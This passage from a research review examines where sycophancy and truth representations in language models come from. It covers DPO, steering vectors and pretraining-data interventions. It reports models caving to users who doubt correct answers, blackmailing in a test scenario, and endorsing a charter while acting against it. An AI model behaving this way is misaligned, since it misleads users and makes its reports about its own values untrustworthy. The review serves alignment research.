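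To test this, they trained OLMo 3 on answers from other pairs of models. The log of the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. The table shows six of the pairs. Before this training, OLMo 3's rate was 12.5%.

| Writer of chosen answers (its rate) | Writer of rejected answers (its rate) | Log ratio | Rate after training |
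|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | +0.2 | 6.6% |

The OLMo 2 rows support the explanation well, because the smaller model is more sycophantic there and choosing its answers raised the rate. The last two rows go against it, because choosing the less sycophantic Qwen3 14B nearly doubled OLMo 3's rate, and reversing the labels halved it. Some other difference between large and small models, such as the quality or style of their answers, must also matter.

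Reversing the original labels almost eliminated capitulation, but it also lowered accuracy on the full MMLU test from 56% to 39%, partly because the model became so wordy that its answers often ran past the length limit.

Most of the effect depended on contrasting the chosen answers with rejected ones. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other training methods that use both kinds of answer gave rates of 32% to 45%, though two of them produced many replies with no readable answer.

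DPO doesn't always raise sycophancy. In the released Tülu 3 8B, it lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, in line with what Yao and colleagues saw. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts but had the two Qwen3 models write the answers, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. DPO on the same prompts can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the answers.

### Searching for sycophancy in the preference pairs

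The chosen answers in OLMo 3's preference data don't agree with users more often than the rejected ones, so this data is not an obvious cause of sycophancy. Only 4% of it consists of conversations with several turns, and in those Blank and colleagues found 11 cases where the user corrects a fact and none where the assistant wrongly gives in. A language model classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

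They next tried to use the model's activations to find the training pairs responsible for sycophancy. They computed a behaviour vector by subtracting the SFT model's average activations on the test conversations from the DPO model's. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one, and scored the pair by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behaviour vector. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work removing the top 30,000 had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

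Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Training on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs supports this. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, close to the full model's rate.

This also means filtering was unlikely to work. If 75,000 random pairs are enough, removing 60,000 of the 260,000 can help only if the scores identify nearly all the pairs that matter. Because filtering failed, we can rule out a small set of responsible pairs that this method can find, but some pairs could still contribute more than others in a way the scores don't capture.

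*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search at the interpretability company Goodfire. The judge labelled less than 1% of the data sycophantic, and more of the answers it labelled sycophantic were rejected than chosen. The researchers then built a new sycophancy vector from the SFT checkpoint alone and removed the 30,000 pairs that activated it most. This lowered sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount.

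The vector was a poor detector of sycophantic text. The tokens that activated it most looked much like those that activated random vectors, and automated descriptions mostly mentioned formatting and sentence boundaries. Yet it steered the model more strongly than the vector from Blank and colleagues. A direction can therefore strongly affect sycophantic behaviour without helping to locate the training examples that strengthen it.

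Fel and colleagues had more success when they left the data unchanged and altered what the model learned from it. During DPO, they penalised the model if its preference for the chosen answer depended on the sycophancy vector. With the best version of the penalty, sycophancy stayed near its SFT level while the model still learned from the preference data. Since the vector came from the SFT checkpoint, this suggests DPO increased sycophancy through a direction the model already had.

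### The case for pretraining and SFT

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which tests OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three benchmarks. When a model correctly answers a mathematical or medical question, SycEval replies with an argument for a wrong answer. The prompts in a benchmark by Perez and colleagues describe a user's views and ask for the model's own. ELEPHANT tests whether the model validates people who ask for advice or avoids telling them what to do.

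Yang and colleagues claim that preference training is probably not the primary cause of sycophancy, because pretraining and SFT have usually established it already. In the nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's and at least 85% of the final model's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. They accept that it may contribute, and they describe their analysis of the training data as suggestive rather than causal.

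The percentages overstate how much of the final sycophancy was present after SFT. On the opinion benchmark, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. OLMo 3 scored 79.6% after SFT and 93.5% at the end of training, so its SFT score was 85% of its final score. Measured from 50%, the SFT model had 29.6 of the final 43.5 points, or 68%. DPO then added 2.2 points and RLVR added 11.7.

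Scores for base models are harder to interpret. In SycEval, the prompt for base models ended with "Revised Answer:", a cue to change the answer that chat models did not receive. This may help explain why all three base models changed correct answers more often than their SFT versions. On ELEPHANT, a judge found only 15% to 36% of the OLMo 3 base model's replies coherent and relevant, depending on the dataset.

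To identify the data responsible, Yang and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction from 450 opinion questions by subtracting the model's activations at the non-sycophantic answer letter from those at the sycophantic one. They then averaged the model's activations over samples of training text and projected them onto this direction. SFT and preference data had similar average projections overall, though preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052). But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, counting repeated passes, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every model were SFT datasets. They infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

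The highest-scoring datasets make this inference doubtful. In OLMo 3, three of the top four contain mathematics or programming problems. One typical example is a word problem about how much Mr. Johnson's cows weigh compared with last year, and the answer only explains the calculation. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring text tends to include named people and cheerful words. The projection may therefore reflect style more than agreement with a user.

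Average projections are also the wrong quantity for DPO, whose loss depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so anything the two share largely cancels. Yang and colleagues measured this difference too, and the chosen answers had higher projections on average in all three families. The gap was small, and in OLMo 3 the median difference was zero. Still, a small average difference over many pairs would be expected if the signal is as diffuse as Blank and colleagues propose.

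The number of examples is also a poor predictor of their influence. OLMo 3's SFT stage went through about 2.15 million examples twice, yet a single pass over 75,000 preference pairs afterwards more than doubled how often the model gave in when a user merely expressed doubt. Much of the SFT data also comes from chat models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preference training could have affected the SFT data this way, which their comparison can't detect.

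### Why the same model gives different dates

The results for OLMo 3 7B are consistent when the tests are grouped by what the user does. The first two rows of the table come from Blank and colleagues, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| What the user does | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubts a correct answer, names no other | not tested | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
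| names a wrong option after a correct answer | not tested | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| argues for a specific wrong answer (SycEval) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| describes their own views, then asks for the model's | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| asks for advice (ELEPHANT) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The rate doubles at DPO only in the first row. When the user named a wrong option, the SFT model already gave in almost every time, so DPO could hardly raise the rate. SycEval's challenges also always name a wrong answer, which may be why Yang and colleagues saw a rise of only 3.3 points at DPO. In OLMo 3, then, DPO extended existing capitulation from cases where the user supplies an alternative to cases where the user merely expresses doubt.

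The measured change in capitulation also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Huang and Cai found less capitulation in the Instruct model than in the base model, while Blank and colleagues found more in the Instruct model than in the SFT model. Both can be true if SFT lowers capitulation and later stages partly reverse the drop. SycEval shows this pattern, with a drop of 17.9 points at SFT and a rise of 7.4 afterwards, although the "Revised Answer:" prompt probably inflates the base score.

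Two of ELEPHANT's sycophancy measures moved in opposite directions at DPO. On Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the share of replies that validated the poster rose from 74.0% to 87.6%. The share that accepted the poster's framing of the situation fell from 87.7% to 70.5%, but ELEPHANT's average leaves out this measure. A developer could therefore report that DPO made OLMo 3 either more or less sycophantic, depending on which measure they used.

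Yao and colleagues saw little capitulation to bare doubt in base models, whereas Huang and Cai saw it in most lineages. The number of answer options is a likely explanation for this disagreement, and running four-option questions with planted answers on the same checkpoints would test it. For the other kinds of sycophancy, the evidence favours an early origin. Base models already lean toward suggested answers, and in OLMo 3 yielding in dialogue rose sharply at mid-training. DPO can then greatly strengthen capitulation or weaken it, depending on the answers used in training.

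### When steering and behaviour diverge

The effect of steering and the rate at which a model yields without steering could change in opposite directions during DPO, but this has not yet been shown for sycophancy. The earliest persona vector for sycophancy worked about as well on OLMo 3 after DPO as before, and Yang and colleagues steered only base and final models.

This could happen because a higher starting rate leaves less room to increase. Suppose steering always adds 1 to the log-odds of a sycophantic answer. The table applies this increase to the rates for bare doubt before and after DPO, and for stated opinions after SFT and in the final model.

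| Test | Rate without steering | Rate with steering | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare doubt, SFT | 12.5% | 28.0% | 15.5 |
| bare doubt, DPO | 31.6% | 55.7% | 24.1 |
| stated opinions, SFT | 79.6% | 91.4% | 11.8 |
| stated opinions, final model | 93.5% | 97.5% | 4.0 |

For stated opinions, the same push appears only a third as strong in the final model, even though the direction is unchanged. For bare doubt, it appears stronger, because the starting rate moves closer to 50%, where a given push changes the rate most. A lack of room for the rate to rise can therefore explain weaker steering only when the starting rate is already high.

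Capitulation can also rise because a model's preference for its original answer weakens. In Yao and colleagues' terms, suppose an objection has a push of 2 against a lead of 3 before DPO, and a push of 1.5 against a lead of 1 afterwards. The answer changes only after DPO, even though the push is smaller. This doesn't seem to have happened in OLMo 2, where leads grew at every stage, but nobody has measured leads and pushes across OLMo 3's DPO stage.

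A weak steering effect may also mean that researchers chose a poor vector or layer. At the layer Yang and colleagues selected in the final OLMo 3 model, steering strongly toward sycophancy raised a judge's score by only 0.8 points out of 100, while steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 11.0. The score without steering was 27, so it had room to rise. When they instead combined vectors from all layers and added them throughout the network, the score rose to 58.

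In their multiple-choice test, steering toward sycophancy lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 80% to 69%. The sycophantic answer was "Disagree" in about a third of the questions, and strong steering tended to make the models answer "Agree" whatever the user believed. A vector like this could appear weaker or stronger at DPO because the model's preference for the word "Agree" had changed, even if its tendency to side with users had not.

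## Changing the pretraining data or changing the later training: experiments

Researchers can extract a working sycophancy vector from OLMo 3 very early in pretraining, but preference training near the end of training more than doubled how often the model gave in to a doubtful user. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model could take the early vector as a reason to change the pretraining data, or the late increase as a reason to leave that data alone. Choosing between these options requires experiments that change the data at one stage and then measure the finished model. Several teams have run such experiments, but most measured toxicity or general alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend) rather than honesty.

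### From onset to intervention

To choose between changing the pretraining data and changing the later training, a developer needs to know how much a change at each stage would alter the model's final behaviour. A feature's onset shows only when the feature began to exist. If a feature forms in the first 1% of pretraining, the text in that 1% must have produced it, but changing that text is not necessarily the best remedy.

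A feature that forms early may be easy to redirect later. Laubrock redirected one in OLMo 2 with a little fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues almost eliminated capitulation in OLMo 3 by reversing its preference labels, though this reduced accuracy somewhat. Neither study changed the pretraining text.

Conversely, a behaviour that appears late may depend on early data. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, then taught it mathematics with reinforcement learning. On competition-level problems, reinforcement learning worked less well than supervised fine-tuning. When they added 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining, reinforcement learning improved the model much more. A model four times the size, trained on the original text, started with higher accuracy but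 gained little more from it. The skill would appear to emerge during reinforcement learning, but how well that stage worked depended largely on the pretraining text.

Removing undesirable text could backfire. One version of the toy model behind the truth co-occurrence hypothesis learned no truth signal when trained only on true statements. Deleting every falsehood from a corpus might therefore prevent a model from learning to distinguish true statements from false ones. This has not been tested for false statements in web text, but experiments with toxic text have found something similar.

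### Toxic and unsafe text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using human preferences during pretraining, in models with about 100 million parameters. The best was conditional training, in which a reward model scores the training text and the language model learns to predict each passage given its score. The language model still learns from undesirable text, but users can ask it for the desirable kind.

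Conditional training reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and performed as well as ordinary pretraining on other tasks, both before and after fine-tuning for those tasks. It worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), lists two exceptions. Filtering did better on a coding benchmark, and a method that directly lowers the probability of bad text was better at resisting adversarial prompts in the toxicity tests. Korbak and colleagues mention falsehoods among the things models learn to imitate, but they tested only offensive text, personal information and code quality.

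Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained OLMo-1B models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. Their reasoning was that a model has more features than dimensions, so a rare feature has to share its direction with others. They measured this overlap as

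entanglement of feature i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a feature's direction with length 1. In a toy transformer with 12 features and 4 dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has read more toxic text should have a toxicity direction that researchers can push on with fewer side effects.

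Results from the larger models gave some support to this idea. Linear probes for toxicity were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but probes on more of the attention heads reached high accuracy. The table compares the models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text on prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

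| Applied after pretraining | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Adding 4chan text to the pretraining data made the base model more toxic but the corrected model less toxic. DPO lowered toxicity by 2.5 points in the clean model and by 22 points in the model trained on 10% 4chan text. Evaluating only the base models would have favoured the wrong dataset. However, there was hardly any benefit with SFT, and strong steering did more damage to the 10% model's predictions. The fairest comparison is between weak steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean one, which gave similar toxicity on ToxiGen at losses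 of 2.65 and 2.88 respectively.

Because Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, the models given 4chan posts trained on up to 28% more text. Forum posts also differ from filtered web pages in ways other than toxicity. A control with posts from a polite forum would show whether the toxicity itself mattered. The amount of 4chan text mattered, since the benefit for steering peaked at 10% and then shrank.

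In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) keep the information in harmful text but change how it is presented. They rewrite harmful web pages to explain the danger, turn the worst pages into requests followed by refusals, and insert a special tag into harmful passages. While the model writes, a search procedure can then discard drafts that the model is likely to follow with the tag.

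*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data in 1.7-billion-parameter models with a budget of 600 billion tokens. One model received the data from the start, one after 20% of pretraining and one after 60%. The latter two trained only on safe text until then, and a fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest base and instruction-tuned models. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals, starting at about 20% worked best. With the tag-based search, starting from the beginning worked best at every stage. The changes did not clearly reduce capability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2%, 36.7% and 35.6% for the three starting points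 and 36.1% for the safe-only model.

Sam and colleagues also trained probes to separate safe from unsafe text. The probes worked best when the changes began at the start, especially with tags. The model with the clearest internal feature was not the safest under ordinary sampling, so a developer can't choose a schedule by probe accuracy alone.

Models that started earlier also saw more of the altered text, so they differ in amount as well as timing. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. But Li and colleagues found an optimal amount of toxic text. If there is also an optimal amount of safety text, the same pattern could appear even if timing had no effect.

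### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contains a lot of text about AI, including stories in which it turns against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion in mid-training. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers about AIs that behave well or badly, which made up about 1% of the text in both stages.

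The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Of these, 2,671 were drawn from articles and 1,503 from a textbook. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the scenarios in the article questions, but not for those in the textbook questions. The table gives the share of questions on which the base models chose the misaligned option.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
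|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| with documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| with documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, including on the questions without matching documents. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned option on 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary model, although it had done worse before post-training.

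Tice and colleagues also tried adding 500 million tokens of aligned documents in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, this model gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout, which used about ten times as much synthetic text. The late version lost less capability, with an average benchmark score of 0.47, compared with 0.45 for the version with documents throughout and 0.49 for the ordinary model. These results suggest that an intervention doesn't need to come early, even if the behaviour it targets originates in early data.

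The questions cover deception and sycophancy along with power-seeking and other risks, but the headline scores combine them all and so measure general alignment. The scores are also based on which option a model picks in a short scenario, which may be weak evidence of how it would treat a real user.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents in a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained it on 340 million tokens of either aligned or misaligned documents, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. The expected differences shrank on the questions from Tice and colleagues and mostly disappeared on more realistic tests.

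One of those tests does concern honesty. It replays the last turn of real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception, and another model checks the written reasoning for signs of deception. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly. On several other tests, both kinds of document improved behaviour, perhaps because they made the topic of alignment more prominent. The experiment used only one amount of data at one stage of training, so the effects might have lasted longer with more data or if the data had been added earlier.

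Anthropic's results are more favourable. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) mid-trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could still adopt different values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about admirable AIs. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this method lasted through reinforcement learning.

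The outcome may depend on whether later training allows the documents to have an effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some documents describe AIs that follow a fair-allocation charter, and others describe AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of charter documents, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost favour the same crew.

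When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew lowered this to 13%, though the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. In honesty research, asking a model about its values is therefore an unreliable way to measure an intervention, because its answers can stop matching its behaviour after very little training.

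The documents' effect also extended weakly to rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These models learned an invented task in a simplified pipeline, and most conditions were run only once, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial assistants.

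### Experiments closer to honesty

The experiment most relevant to truth representations is Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. Researchers often give a model new beliefs by training it on synthetic documents that take those beliefs for granted. Nutter and colleagues compared doing this before and after post-training. To avoid repeating post-training each time, they trained the base model on the documents and transferred the change in its weights:

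grafted model = chat model + (base model after documents − base model).

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.1 after training on the documents and 1.4 in the chat model, it is 1.5 in the grafted model.

The documents described AI systems with odd habits and mentioned invented companies and people. Ideally, the model would treat these companies and people as real without changing its other beliefs. The researchers measured belief by the probability that the model would complete a sentence with "real" instead of "fictional". They also trained truth probes on unrelated facts and applied them to statements claiming that various things exist. The table shows averages over four sets of documents for Qwen3-14B.

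| Measure | Unmodified chat model | Documents after post-training | Documents on base model, then grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| belief in the documents' inventions | 25.1% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| gap in belief between real and unrelated made-up things | 87.4 points | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| the same gap according to truth probes | 30.0 points | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| expression of the intended habit | 24.5% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
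| capability tests | 80.7% | 75.1% | 77.6% |

Both methods taught the intended beliefs, but training the chat model damaged its general ability to judge what is real much more. The trained chat model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the grafted model and 1% for the original. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern for beliefs. However, the grafted Llama expressed the intended habits much less than the trained chat version (42.5% compared with 74.6%), so learning about a habit did not reliably make the model adopt it.

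This evidence concerns truth representations, not whether a model says what it represents. It also compares the end of base training with post-training and doesn't test earlier insertion. Within those limits, the training stage clearly mattered. In OLMo 3, Nutter and colleagues found that only weight changes learned before post-training largely avoided the damage, whether the team added them to the SFT, DPO or final model.

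A simple change to the later training also removed much of the damage. Adding a tag to the start of each document lowered the Qwen chat model's average belief in made-up things from 58.8% to 27.7%, though it also weakened the intended habit by 12.8 points. Some of the harm therefore comes from how developers train a chat model on documents, and they can reduce it without going back to the base model.

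A second result related to honesty comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who trained models on the same information about Claude's principles, presented either as documents or as answers to a user's questions. Models trained on documents recalled the principles better and made up less about them. The researchers suggest that when a model is trained on an answer containing facts it doesn't know, it may learn both the facts and the habit of inventing facts when asked. That would favour documents for teaching knowledge, although the test covered only one subject.

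Labeling sources as reliable or unreliable would be a more direct way to influence truthfulness. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge sources, notes that pretraining usually mixes documents without identifying their sources, so a model has to infer reliability mostly from style. The paper suggests conditional pretraining as a possible remedy but does not test it.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) comes close to such a test. It puts each document's web address before the text for the first 90% of pretraining and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the finished model can work without one. This made training more efficient, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could steer the model's output. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source. Joshi and colleagues' small models used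 this kind of structure to separate truthful from untruthful agents, but *Metadata Conditioning* did not measure truthfulness.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) cites earlier work in which tags for source reliability helped models favour better information during fine-tuning. A pretraining experiment could label encyclopedias and conspiracy forums differently, then remove the labels near the end of training. Researchers could train truth probes on the resulting model and on a control model trained with random labels. There seem to be no published experiments of this kind, nor any that change how often pretraining text expresses uncertainty or that add documents about sycophancy alone.

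### The case for changing later training

Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs, so they did only one run per condition. A developer also has to repeat post-training before learning whether a change to the pretraining text helped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as potentially expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback.

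Researchers can try many more versions of fine-tuning data than of pretraining data, and these attempts can matter more than the amount of data. Kutasov and colleagues began with about 30 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant resists temptation, which lowered the rate of misaligned actions in three test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. After they improved the assistant's explanations, a similar amount of data lowered the rate to about 3%, and 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. They then matched that result with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These gains are in general alignment, but being able to revise the data repeatedly would also help with honesty.

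Post-training has also improved honesty itself. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models, which avoid or misstate some politically sensitive facts, on examples of honest answers. In some examples, the assistant first gives a dishonest answer and then admits it when the user asks. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, included as a control, also led to high honesty scores, so the honesty examples can't explain all of the gains. Fine-tuning may restore honest answers even without such examples, perhaps by weakening the models' tendency to censor.

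*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) improved calibration by rewarding accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Filtering the preference data did little to change sycophancy, but changing which models wrote the answers had large effects. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Alignment improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training scenarios, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

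Later training also has weaknesses. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to a test could improve the test score without reducing misalignment elsewhere. Laubrock's fine-tuning on news texts likewise made the model worse at judging chat messages. Changing the pretraining data doesn't always require a full run, because documents can be added in the last 1% of base training, which takes far less compute. Kutasov and colleagues report the best results from combining documents with good examples of behaviour.

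### Forking a run at several checkpoints

None of these experiments isolates the effect of timing. Tice and colleagues used ten times as much synthetic text when they inserted it early, and the intervention by Sam and colleagues lasted longer when it started earlier. A better design is to copy, or fork, one training run at several checkpoints and give every copy the same intervention.

Bansal and colleagues have already used this design to study reasoning. They took checkpoints from their 50-billion-token run and applied the same reinforcement learning to each. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, this raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens, it worked as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Between those points, however, some repetitions of the reinforcement learning produced no improvement at all, and the reported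 figures exclude them. A study with one repetition per checkpoint could easily have concluded that the model became able to learn from reinforcement earlier or later than it did.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, took checkpoints from models of several sizes pretrained on chess games, gave each the same fine-tuning, and then trained it on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining improved faster and ended up stronger. The same was true of a 1-billion-parameter language model when they started the later training from checkpoints taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

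These forks show when a model becomes ready to learn something. To find the best time to change the data, researchers would also need to finish pretraining after each change and apply the same post-training. They could then compute

effect at t = result with the intervention at checkpoint t − result of a control forked at t.

The control should train on the same number of new tokens in the same style, but without the content under test. Subtracting its result from the test run's result removes the effects of restarting the run and of training on extra documents. Forks from different checkpoints may also differ in learning rate, which usually falls during pretraining, and the same documents will change the weights more at a high rate. Researchers could measure this effect by repeating one fork with the learning rate of another.

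Suppose a team forks a model's pretraining at the 10%, 50% and 90% points and, in each fork, adds documents in which assistants politely stand by correct answers. After post-training, every control model abandons 30% of its correct answers when a user objects. If the models trained on the added documents abandon 12%, 20% and 27%, in order of fork, adding the documents early works best. If they abandon 27%, 20% and 12%, later training has partly erased the early change. If all three abandon about 15%, timing hardly matters and the team can choose the cheapest option. Any of these results could occur with a sycophancy direction that first appears after 0.2% of pretraining.

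A fourth fork, after pretraining, would train the chat model on the same documents, or on the same lessons written as conversations. Nutter and colleagues have compared different starting points within OLMo 3's post-training. Forks from its pretraining checkpoints would extend their experiment to the period when truth and sycophancy directions form.

Finishing the runs from 10%, 50% and 90% takes 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1, or 1.5 full runs. With a control for each and three repetitions, the total is nine full runs. At the compute per run that Tice and colleagues report, nine runs would take about 180,000 GPU-hours before post-training. Li and colleagues trained each of their 1-billion-parameter models in at most 192 GPU-hours, so a university group could run a small version. The main difficulty would be finding questions that such a small model can answer, because it must be able to produce a correct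 answer before it can switch away from it.
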